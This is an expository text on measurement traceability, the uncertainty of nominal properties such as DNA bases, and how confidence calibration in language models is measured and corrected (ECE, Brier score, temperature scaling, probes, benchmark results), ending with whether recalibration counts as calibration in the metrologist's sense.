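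Under JCGM's sixth note, a comparison between two standards may count as a calibration if people use it to check one of them and, where necessary, correct its value and uncertainty. Suppose three institutes measure the same travelling thermometer in identical baths and get 38.500, 38.501 and 38.512 °C, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.002. The third value differs from the others by more than those uncertainties readily explain, so the third institute looks for a cause, finds a contaminated cell and replaces it. Nobody knew the right answer beforehand, and at the next comparison one of the other institutes may turn out to be at fault. Possolo and colleagues hold that a consensus value from such an exercise is itself traceable, provided every participant's result was traceable and the organisers collected the evidence of that.

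Agreement between two institutes is weak evidence that a third is wrong. If the two had bought their cells from the same supplier, both cells could contain the same contaminant, and the third institute could have the only clean one. Finding the cause of a discrepancy therefore matters more than knowing which result most institutes got.

### References outside the SI

A chain need not end at an SI unit. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a technician who looks at 100 white blood cells from a patient and finds that 63 are neutrophils, a common type. By convention a count is traceable to the number one, which they consider about as informative as saying that 63 × 1 = 63. Counting requires a standard for assigning the number, for which the whole numbers suffice, and a standard for what to count. For the second, they suggest a varied collection of neutrophil images with a description of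 identifying features, such as a nucleus with several lobes. Zoologists similarly keep one specimen as the reference for a species, and may add one of the other sex when the two look quite different, as mallards do.

The technician's count needs an uncertainty too, and a simple statistical model gives 63 plus or minus 8, mostly because another smear of the same blood would contain a slightly different mix. None of this involves the SI, which has no definition of a neutrophil. The same limitation applies, less obviously, to a baby aspirin. It contains 81 milligrams of acetylsalicylic acid, and that mass can be traceable to the kilogram, but the SI does not define acetylsalicylic acid.

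Mineralogists rank hardness on the Mohs scale, whose reference is a set of ten minerals from talc to diamond. A specimen that scratches apatite, the fifth, but not orthoclase, the sixth, lies between them. Anyone can make such a result traceable by doing the scratch test with a proper set of the minerals. The scale gives only an order, so the difference in hardness between apatite and orthoclase need not equal the difference between any other neighboring pair.

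For many biological medicines, the reference is a batch of material. Two preparations of a clotting factor may contain the same mass of protein but differ in how well they make blood clot, so a doctor cannot determine the dose from mass alone. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore issues ampoules of a reference preparation and assigns each ampoule a number of International Units. Manufacturers compare their product's activity with the ampoule's. When stocks run low, a group of laboratories compares a new batch with the old one, and WHO assigns the new batch a value. The unit depends on the material, as the kilogram once depended on a metal cylinder, but laboratories use up the ampoules. Similarly, the CIPM decided in 2015 that certain measurements of isotope ratios that could not yet be traceable to the SI should be traceable to agreed international materials.

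A certified reference material is a substance, uniform and stable enough for its purpose, whose certificate gives the value of some property, its uncertainty and a statement of traceability. NIST sells one with 28.8 nanograms of a form of vitamin D per millilitre, which a hospital laboratory can use to check whether its analyser gives that value. Buying the material, like buying a calibrated thermometer, does not by itself make the laboratory's results traceable. The laboratory also has to store the material properly, use it as the certificate prescribes and stop using it when the certificate expires. Certificates can also change. NIST issued one for a cast-iron material in 1999 and reissued it twenty years later after re-evaluating the uncertainties.

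Laboratory medicine depends so heavily on such references that the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine keeps a shared database of them. According to BIPM's 2026 account, the database has around 1,000 entries and receives about 100 submissions a year. Its organisers want every manufacturer of diagnostic tests to use it when claiming that results are accurate.

### Properties that have no size

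Most of the references above are for properties whose values can at least be ordered. The values of a nominal property, such as blood group or species, are names, so one can ask only whether two things have the same name. Possolo and colleagues hold that assigning such a value can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises, though never to the SI.

One of their cases is the identity of a base at a particular position in a strand of DNA. Making it traceable means comparing the base with a standard for, say, adenine. The comparison may involve quantities such as a mass spectrum, which shows the masses of the fragments into which a molecule breaks. NIST publishes reference spectra for this purpose. The uncertainty can be a set of probabilities, for example 93% adenine, 4% guanine, 2% cytosine and 1% thymine, but it can't be a margin, because there is nothing between adenine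 and guanine. The 93% is similar in form to the 90% that the pharmacy's language model attached to its answer about the eye drops, but it comes with a reference for adenine.

NIST also certifies a powdered plant material as coming from *Ginkgo biloba*. Staff sequenced the plant's DNA to identify the species and expressed the uncertainty on a scale of four grades, from "Ambiguous" to "Most Confident". NIST certifies an identity only at the highest grade. A verbal scale gives less information than a probability, but using one may be more honest when nobody has the data to defend a figure such as 98%.

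There is still no settled general way to state such uncertainty. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) at Britain's National Physical Laboratory note in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that the vocabulary's third edition includes the term "nominal property" but defines no concepts for evaluating the uncertainty of one, and that the standard guide to uncertainty does not address it either. The guide's supplement on conformity comes closest, because it covers using a measured quantity to decide, for example, whether the mercury in a water sample exceeds a limit. But that limit is fixed, whereas a program that learns to classify satellite images may have learned from wrongly labelled examples, which adds to the uncertainty of everything it classifies.

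Bilson and colleagues propose giving every possible class a probability and passing these probabilities on to later calculations, as metrologists already do with the spread of a quantity. Their examples are land cover seen from space and irregular heartbeats detected by wearable devices. The proposal fits the DNA case. It depends heavily on the probabilities, though, because an unchecked 93% would be passed on in the same form as one backed by years of evidence.

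The vocabulary's draft fourth edition, as ISO circulated it, treats nominal properties more fully, in a chapter of twenty entries parallel to the older chapters on quantities. The entries include standards, calibration, traceability and uncertainty for these properties. The draft uses "examination" for establishing a nominal property and reserves "measurement" for quantities, which still include ordinal properties such as Mohs hardness. Most of the new entries derive from a 2018 vocabulary for clinical laboratories, where staff routinely identify bacteria and blood groups.

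When JCGM asked its member organisations whether "measurement" should expand to cover nominal properties, it got firm answers on both sides and left the definition unchanged. A later comment submitted through ISO argued that analytical chemists have long spoken of qualitative measurement, that identifying a substance depends on measuring quantities, and that a second set of terms would cause confusion. The working group replied that the scope of "measurement" was a strategic matter, and that it and JCGM had agreed on a separate chapter for nominal properties. NIST's quality manual already uses a broader definition of measurement, which Possolo and colleagues apply to the identity of a DNA base.

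If identification is a kind of measurement, the existing rules on traceability and uncertainty apply to it, with adjustments. If it is a separate activity, somebody has to work out a counterpart for each rule. Uncertainty has already proved difficult to define. One proposal would have redefined measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains after measuring. Because this definition contained no mathematics, it would have suited names as well as numbers. About 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025. Two thirds of the roughly 450 who gave an opinion were in favour, but half also wanted more justification. The two working groups could not agree, and the draft kept the old definition of measurement uncertainty and, for nominal properties, the one from the 2018 clinical vocabulary.

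JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records the decision to send the draft to the member organisations for a six-month vote. If they accept it, the working group will consider editorial comments before publication and hold substantive technical ones for a future edition. Anyone who wants "measurement" to include identification, such as identifying a ginkgo leaf, would then have to propose it again for the fifth edition.

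## Confidence calibration in language models

No single check can show that 93% was the right probability for adenine, or 90% for four weeks. Weather forecasters faced the same problem much earlier, because on any given day it either rains or stays dry. Many of the tools researchers now apply to language models' confidence come from weather forecasting.

### From rain forecasts to answers

A forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance, and likewise for every other figure she uses. For a language model, the event is a correct answer instead of rain. If C is the confidence attached to an answer, and Z is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, perfect calibration means

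Pr(Z = 1 | C = p) = p

for every value of p, which puts the earlier definition into symbols.

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that scoring methods tempted forecasters to hedge by issuing the forecast that would score best instead of the one they believed. His formula added up squared errors over every category, so for rain or no rain it gives twice the modern score. In 1973 Allan Murphy, an American meteorologist, showed how to divide Brier's score into three parts, one of which measures calibration.

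Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, and traditionally require only that a person's beliefs be coherent, meaning that no set of bets based on them is certain to lose money. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. He considered this a problem for the theory, because real forecasters are often badly calibrated and a coherent one cannot allow for that possibility in advance.

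Dawid's theorem depends on feedback, but a language model in an ordinary test answers a thousand questions without being told whether its earlier answers were correct. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the model to be well calibrated, so its calibration has to be measured.

### Scoring a hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

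| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07

Real models give many different confidence values, so researchers sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.76, the accuracy is 0.73 and the ECE is only 0.03, because the overconfidence at 0.9 partly cancels the underconfidence at 0.5.

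Chance also produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same mix of confidences on 100 other questions would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average, because 50 answers given at 0.9 confidence rarely include exactly 45 correct ones. An ECE of 0.07 from 100 answers is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

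Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²

A correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the 50 answers at 0.9 add 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 8.5. The answers at 0.7 add 6.3. Each answer at 0.5 adds 0.25 whether it is right or wrong, so those answers add 5. The sum is 19.8, and dividing it by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.198.

Murphy's division of the score is

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

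Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps, here 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0070. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between each group's success rate and the overall rate of 0.73, here 0.5 × 0.07² + 0.3 × 0.03² + 0.2 × 0.13² = 0.0061. Uncertainty, which is different from measurement uncertainty, is the variance of the outcomes, 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.1971, and depends only on the share of answers that are correct. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.1980.

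If the model gave the same answers but attached a confidence of 0.73 to every one, all 100 would fall in one group with no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE would be 0. Reliability and resolution would both be zero, leaving a Brier score of 0.197. This constant confidence is as uninformative as the uniform 60% described earlier, yet it does better than the original model on both measures. The original model's Brier score is higher because its miscalibration adds 0.0070, slightly more than the 0.0061 it subtracts by separating better answers from worse ones.

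The Brier score, where lower is better, still has an advantage over ECE. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 0.8 but states 0.9, her expected score worsens from 0.16 to 0.17. ECE lacks this property, as Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibration Is Not Enough* with a simulation of 100,000 questions of random difficulty. A predictor that always gave 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 but a Brier score of 0.25. Another that gave each question's chance of success, without looking at the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.17.

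Researchers therefore often report a third figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant confidence of 0.73 has an AUROC of 0.50, the same as a coin toss, and the original model has an AUROC of 0.60.

### Recalibration

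A developer who sees the table might replace 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.5 with 0.6, and leave 0.7 unchanged, much as a laboratory uses a calibration curve. On the same 100 answers, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.191. The whole improvement comes from reliability. Resolution and AUROC stay the same because the answers keep the same order.

However, the ECE of 0 doesn't show that the correction works, because giving every group its own observed success rate always produces an ECE of 0 on the same data, even if the grader had tossed a coin for each verdict. The change from 0.5 to 0.6 is based on 12 correct answers out of 20, and a model that is right half the time gets at least 12 about one time in four. If its true rate at that level is 0.5, the correction has made an accurate confidence inaccurate, and the expected Brier score for those answers rises from 0.25 to 0.26. Developers therefore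 fit the correction on one set of graded questions and measure its effect on another.

The best-known method dates from 2017, when Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the large image classifiers of the time were overconfident, whereas a much smaller network of a 1990s design was fairly well calibrated. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T, before that step:

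pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With two classes and raw scores of 3 and 1, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 0.88 when T is 1 and 0.73 when T is 2. The same class still has the highest score, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of graded examples.

A single parameter can make only limited corrections. In the example, a T of about 1.6 lowers 0.9 to 0.8, but it also lowers 0.7 to 0.63 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Multiplying by 0.45 and adding 0.41 turns the three levels into about 0.80, 0.69 and 0.60. Isotonic regression allows any rule that never reverses the order of two confidences. It can fit the example exactly, but with few graded answers it fits noise more easily.

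Xia and colleagues applied Platt scaling to probabilities from language models and found that its effect varied by question set. The average expected calibration error (ECE) across their models fell from 0.39 to 0.28 on PopQA, whose questions are largely about little-known people and things, but rose from 0.08 to 0.10 on SciQ, which contains science questions. The AUROC did not change, remaining at 0.84 on PopQA and 0.68 on SciQ.

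### Three ways to get a number

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score. An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, but a language model outputs text, so researchers have to decide what to use as its confidence.

The first option is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words) as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. In reply to the pharmacy's question about eye drops, for example, a model might give "four weeks" a probability of 0.5 and "28 days" a probability of 0.3. Both mean the same thing, so either figure understates how strongly the model favours that answer. A long sentence also gets a tiny probability just because it is long.

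One way around this, known as P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compute a probability from the scores for the next token. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) take the highest raw score among the spellings of "True", subtract the highest among the spellings of "False", and convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1, so that a difference of 2 becomes 0.88. They tested ten models whose weights anyone can download, in six languages on three question sets. Confidence was badly calibrated throughout, with average ECEs between 0.27 and 0.37. Changing only the language in which they asked whether the answer was true moved the ECE by up to 0.04. Matching the language of the answer to that of the question improved the AUROC on two of the three sets but did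 not improve calibration.

Another way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. These percentages tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the confidence scores for wrong answers also clustered near the top.

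The third way is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Deciding which answers agree is easy for multiple choice and harder for free text. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to group answers with the same meaning. Their method, Sem-ECE, draws 50 answers to each question and takes the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share as the confidence. It then grades the answer against a reference and computes the ECE in ten bins. If 30 of the 50 replies about the eye drops are "four weeks" or "28 days", 15 are "six weeks" and 5 are something else, the answer is four weeks and the confidence is 0.6.

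That share tends to be too high because the same replies are used both to choose the most common answer and to measure its share. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one among 50 replies has an average share of about 56%, not 50%. Sem-ECE therefore has a second version, which uses half of the replies to choose the answer and the other half to measure its share, then averages the results over ten random splits. This removes the upward bias but adds an apparently smaller downward one, since the answer chosen from the first half is sometimes not the model's most frequent. Both biases shrink as the number of replies grows.

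Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared both versions with stated percentages for five commercial models on three sets of questions. The split-sample version had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.52 for stated percentages.

Part of this advantage may be an artefact. The models were overconfident on these sets, so a method that produces lower confidence values will tend to get a lower ECE, whether or not it measures agreement better. The paper shows mathematically that, for a range of moderately hard questions, the split-sample version has the lower ECE but gives an estimate farther from the value that unlimited sampling would give. The researchers also counted a missing percentage as 100%, which makes stated confidence look worse, and they used GPT-5.4 to group the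 answers, including its own.

A model's answers can also agree with each other and be wrong, because a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it every time. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's answers agreed with each other about 84% of the time on average, but it got only 48% of the questions right. Its stated percentages were better calibrated than its agreement, with an ECE of 0.20 against 0.35. The questions in all three sets, like the one about eye drops, have short reference answers. The method would be much harder to apply to a page of advice about flying with insulin, where 50 replies might fall into 50 groups.

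### The same models on different questions

ConfidenceBench, the test of stated percentages introduced earlier, covers 15 commercial models current in early 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training, and asked each model every question three times. Fifty questions are physical puzzles, 50 are calculations with several steps, and 50 ask for an exact word from a well-known book. The other 50 ask about things that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt tells the model to answer with a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, where 25 means a random guess among the four options.

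Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, 0.103 each, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The ranking was different on ECE, where the volunteer came first with 0.053, followed by GPT-5 at its standard setting with 0.067, Opus 4.6 with 0.069 and GPT-5 at its high setting with 0.076. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.086.

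The paper treats a lower Brier score as better calibration, but Murphy's decomposition shows that accuracy also affects the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% of the questions correctly, which gives an uncertainty term of about 0.143. Opus 4.6 answered 76% correctly, which gives 0.182. Gemini therefore had an advantage of about 0.04 from accuracy alone, and Opus made up the difference with more informative percentages.

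By the same reasoning, one of the headline findings is less serious than it first appears. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time. A better comparison for each model is the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, scored 0.191 but would have scored 0.220 by always stating 67%, so its percentages were useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat this comparison score, Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched it, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Only Flash-Lite did much worse, with 0.367 against 0.247.

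On the unknowable questions, many models stated 25% confidence, the figure given in the prompt for a guess, but they were right more often than that. Perhaps some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. Such underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, but it shows how much a stated percentage can depend on the wording of the prompt.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues also tested two of these models, and they too asked for confidence as a percentage and used ten equal bins. Their comparison included SimpleQA, PopQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. The table shows each model's accuracy and the ECE of its stated confidence, rounded to two decimals.

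| Question set | Claude Opus 4.6: accuracy | Claude Opus 4.6: ECE | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidenceBench | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| SimpleQA | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| PopQA | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

How well calibrated Opus 4.6 is depends on the questions. Its ECE is more than six times as high on Humanity's Last Exam as on ConfidenceBench, because its accuracy fell much further than its stated confidence. Some of the difference may come from scoring, since ConfidenceBench treated unusable replies as a guess at 25% and the Humanity's Last Exam comparison counted a missing percentage as 100%. The two models rank in the same order on all four sets, so rankings may carry over to new questions better than ECE values do, but two models are too few to establish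 this.

### Changing the wording and changing the answer

A model's confidence should stay the same when a request is reworded and change when the answer changes. Xia and colleagues tested both expectations on ten ways of obtaining a confidence, using 11 models and 1,000 test questions from each of four sets. They first wrote ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much the confidence varied when the answer meant the same. It varied little on SciQ and PopQA, where the average standard deviation was 1 to 11 percentage points, depending on the method, and 1 or 2 points for stated percentages.

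This fits reasonably well with Yeom and colleagues' finding that the language of the request mattered. They switched from English to Hindi or Korean, a bigger change than a paraphrase, and the resulting shift of 0.04 was small compared with the overall ECE of about 0.3.

To test the other expectation, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence in answers that meant different things. They subtracted the variation among answers with the same meaning, so a result of zero means that the content of the answer made no difference to the confidence. Stated percentages scored 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. For the eye drops, a model might give 90% to "four weeks" and 87% to "six months". The two answers can't both be right, so at least one of those percentages is far too high.

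One method performed well overall without using the answer. It fits a small classifier to the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Its ECE was 0.06 on SciQ and 0.08 on PopQA, and it ranked best on average among the ten methods across all the measures. It resembles the simulated predictor that used only the difficulty of the question. Its confidence score could help a user decide which questions to look up elsewhere, but not which of two candidate answers to believe.

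Xia and colleagues tested only factual questions in English, and left out the methods based on agreement among samples.

### Internal signals and stated percentages

That classifier's success suggests that a model's internal state contains information about its chance of being right, even when its stated percentage doesn't reflect it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three families of open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a question, and had the model attempt the question 50 times. Then they fitted a linear regression, called a probe, to predict the share of correct attempts from the activations.

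In one Qwen model, the output of one probe of the activations had a correlation of 0.80 with the observed share of correct attempts. A second probe could predict the confidence percentage that the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so a question's position along one gives little information about its position along the other. When the prompt asked for a solution and a confidence together, related measures of the two directions pointed in opposite ways.

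Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information but don't use it when stating a percentage. To test this, they took the probe's prediction for each question, corrected it by isotonic regression on held-out questions, and shifted the model's activations until the stated percentage came close to the corrected prediction. On a set of mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. Token probabilities were far worse calibrated, with ECEs of 0.68 to 0.75.

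The improvement comes mainly from the probe, whose estimate the intervention turns into a stated percentage. A developer could show users the probe's figure directly. Because the probe depends on graded answers, its success shows that an outside observer can extract a signal from the activations, not that the model can assess itself. The paper's Brier scores are not comparable with those from ConfidenceBench, because Miao and Ungar compared the average stated confidence for a question with the share of 50 attempts that succeeded. This leaves out most of the variance between individual right and wrong answers.

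Developers can also train a model to state better-calibrated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. One reward adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence, so a wrong answer loses 0.81 points at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.04 at 0.2. However, the model learns only from responses it produces, so one that nearly always states 90% or more gets few examples of how a stated confidence of 40% would have scored. After training with this reward, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

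To fix this, they first train the model to use the whole range of percentages. They have it answer each training question 50 times and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the targets average 0.6, the same as the success rate.

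All the training questions were mathematical. Before training, the model's average ECE was 0.34 on eight sets of mathematics problems and 0.47 on eight sets of general questions. Reinforcement learning alone reduced these to 0.14 and 0.31, and adding the preparatory stage reduced them to 0.09 and 0.18. Because ECE after training was about twice as high on the general questions, fresh questions should include some of a different kind from those used in training. Unlike temperature scaling, training also changes the model's answers, so its accuracy has to be measured again.

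### Confidence shared between models

Some businesses send each question to whichever of several models reports the most confidence. That helps only if a model's confidence reflects its own strengths, not just how hard the question looks. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether it does, using 20 models and six sets of questions covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to assess its own capabilities on a particular question, without attempting it, beyond what a signal shared by all models would explain.

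Researchers asked each model whether it could answer a question, yes or no, and separately had it try. For every pair of models, they checked whether the one that said yes did better than the one that said no. The association was tiny, averaging 0.037 on a set of factual questions and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match. Even that disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. The models mostly agreed about which factual questions were hard but differed in how readily they said yes.

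One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with an average association of 0.072 that persisted among equally accurate models. Reasoning models were often solving the problem while deciding whether they could solve it, so their yes-or-no answers reflected the result of an attempt. The association was concentrated in pairs of models in which only one had reasoning training.

Moran and Whiting also asked a representative model for each set the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yeses to predict its success. In six of seven comparisons, the average verdict of all 20 models predicted that model's success better than its own repeated verdicts. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 for the group's verdict and 0.63 for its own. A crude classifier that counted features such as hedging words in the model's reasoning about its confidence reached 0.70, so that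 reasoning contained information missing from the final yes or no.

These findings are compatible with the low ECE that Opus 4.6 achieved on ConfidenceBench, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose two models both state 0.8 on the same easy questions and 0.4 on the same hard ones, and each answers 80% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones correctly. Both are perfectly calibrated, but comparing their stated confidence never shows which one to ask. Miao and Ungar's probe could likewise predict a model's success by detecting a question's difficulty from the activations, without detecting anything specific to that model. One could check by testing whether a probe fitted to one model predicts that model's successes better than another model's.

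Moran and Whiting's evidence does not fully support their paper's title. A single yes or no does not distinguish 55% confidence from 95%, and on some question sets they had removed background passages that may have been necessary to answer the question. Their result still matters to a pharmacist who consults two models. If both are well calibrated on questions like hers, she can use the percentages to decide which answers to check in the leaflet. But if one gives 90% to "four weeks" and the other gives 80% to "six weeks", the higher percentage is little reason to prefer four weeks.

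## Whether confidence calibration is a calibration in the metrologist's sense

With a corrected percentage, the pharmacist can decide which answers to look up. The developer who corrected it went through much the same motions as the laboratory with its two baths, so one can argue that recalibration is a metrological calibration in an unusual setting:

- A laboratory that calibrates an instrument works out how its indications relate to the values of standards, then uses that relation to turn later indications into results.
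- A developer who recalibrates a model works out how its raw confidence relates to the share of correct answers in a graded set, then uses that relation to turn later raw confidence into a better probability.
- Graded answers do for the developer what standards do for the laboratory.
- So recalibration is a metrological calibration.

The description of recalibration is accurate. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), for example, the developer fits a rule to graded cases, and the rule's output then replaces every score the classifier gives, just as the laboratory's straight line replaced 38.35 with 38.50.

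This argument does not cover every use of the phrase "well calibrated", though. A vendor who measures a model's expected calibration error, finds it low and calls the model well calibrated has made the comparison but derived no rule from it. If the vendor checked the error against a limit, a metrologist would call that verification. Training a model to state better percentages is adjustment, because it changes the instrument. Only recalibration includes both steps in the vocabulary's definition, the comparison and the rule derived from it. A thermometer that reads 0.2 degrees low counts as calibrated once its certificate gives the correction, whereas machine-learning researchers would call a model that is 20 points overconfident badly calibrated even if its developer knew the exact error.

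### The instrument and the object

Other terms from the vocabulary fit machine learning easily. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) applies the vocabulary's definitions of repeatability and reproducibility to natural language processing. Repeatability is how closely repeated values agree when conditions stay the same, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change. One of the paper's examples is a torc, an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings gave between 87.2 and 92 grams, a range largely due to conservators cleaning off dirt and corrosion in 1991. Eight attempts to score the same essay-grading program gave between 0.680 and 0.732, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The spread relative to the mean, corrected for the small samples, was 2.6% for the torc and 3.8% for the program.

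Belz asks why computer scientists should adapt the standard terms if the originals work. The original works for precision, but measuring precision takes only repeated measurements, and seven weighings could agree to the milligram on scales that are off by five grams. Museum staff sometimes check their scales with a 10-gram standard weight. The example of the essay-grading program has nothing that corresponds to that weight, so her success with precision doesn't settle whether calibration carries over.

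Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, do use a reference standard, but they assign the roles differently. In the argument above, the model is the instrument and its raw confidence is the indication. In their scheme, the benchmark is the instrument and the AI system is the object being measured. An expected calibration error of 0.07 is then a measured property of the model, like the mass of a parcel, and measuring it does not calibrate the model. Both schemes are coherent. Theirs suits a buyer choosing between two systems, and the other suits a user deciding how far to trust a particular answer given with 90% confidence. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) later called for a research field of "model metrology", which also treats the model as the thing to measure.

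### Graded answers as standards

The vocabulary's definition requires the standards' values to come with uncertainties, but graded answers are normally just marked right or wrong. Part of the missing uncertainty is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, 40 of the 50 answers at 0.9 were correct, which gives a standard uncertainty of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057. A developer could therefore report the corrected confidence as 0.80 ± 0.11. That margin accounts for chance in the selection of the 50 questions, but it assumes that every answer was graded correctly.

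Welty and colleagues examined one such reference standard, WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that at least 13 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers had long used the average ratings as a standard for programs that judge similarity, much as surveyors once used the metre rod. The standard deviation of a pair's ratings averaged 1.7. When Welty and colleagues repeated the exercise with 50 new raters, it averaged 2.06, and the average rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. The passage of time probably explains much of that fall.

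They then took four programs with published scores from 0.74 to 0.84, scored each against the individual raters, and found that chance could explain the difference between any two. Their test seems to treat the programs' scores as independent, although the same raters produced the ratings behind all of them. A rater's quirks should partly cancel when two programs are compared, as the balance's offset does when two objects are weighed on it, so a paired test might have separated some of the programs. Still, the original comparisons had ignored the raters' disagreement.

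Welty and colleagues hold that true values are unknowable, and that treating an average or majority rating as the truth is "not metrologically valid". This is convincing for word similarity, since there is no fact about how similar "king" and "cabbage" are to two decimal places. It is less convincing for questions about eye drops, since a grader can check the answers in the leaflet.

Even a national metrology institute can have trouble finding a standard for a classifier. To test their framework, Bilson and colleagues needed the correct land cover (forest, cropland, grassland or settlement) for 189,142 pixels in satellite images of a 20-kilometre square in Scotland. They took the labels from existing maps, and kept a pixel only if its class had stayed the same for three years and the classifier that produced the maps had given that class a probability above 95%. The old classifier's most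 confident output therefore served as the standard for the new one. This is a kind of traceability chain, but somebody would have to check the old classifier's 95% before it could count as a stated uncertainty.

Errors in an answer key can make a model's calibration worse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence, but one answer in ten in the key is wrong. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer, the grader marks only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the model's answers correct. The developer then lowers the stated confidence to 81% to match, which makes it less accurate. If the model and the key both copied their errors from the same outdated leaflets, the grader marks every copied error correct, and the adjustment raises the model's confidence instead.

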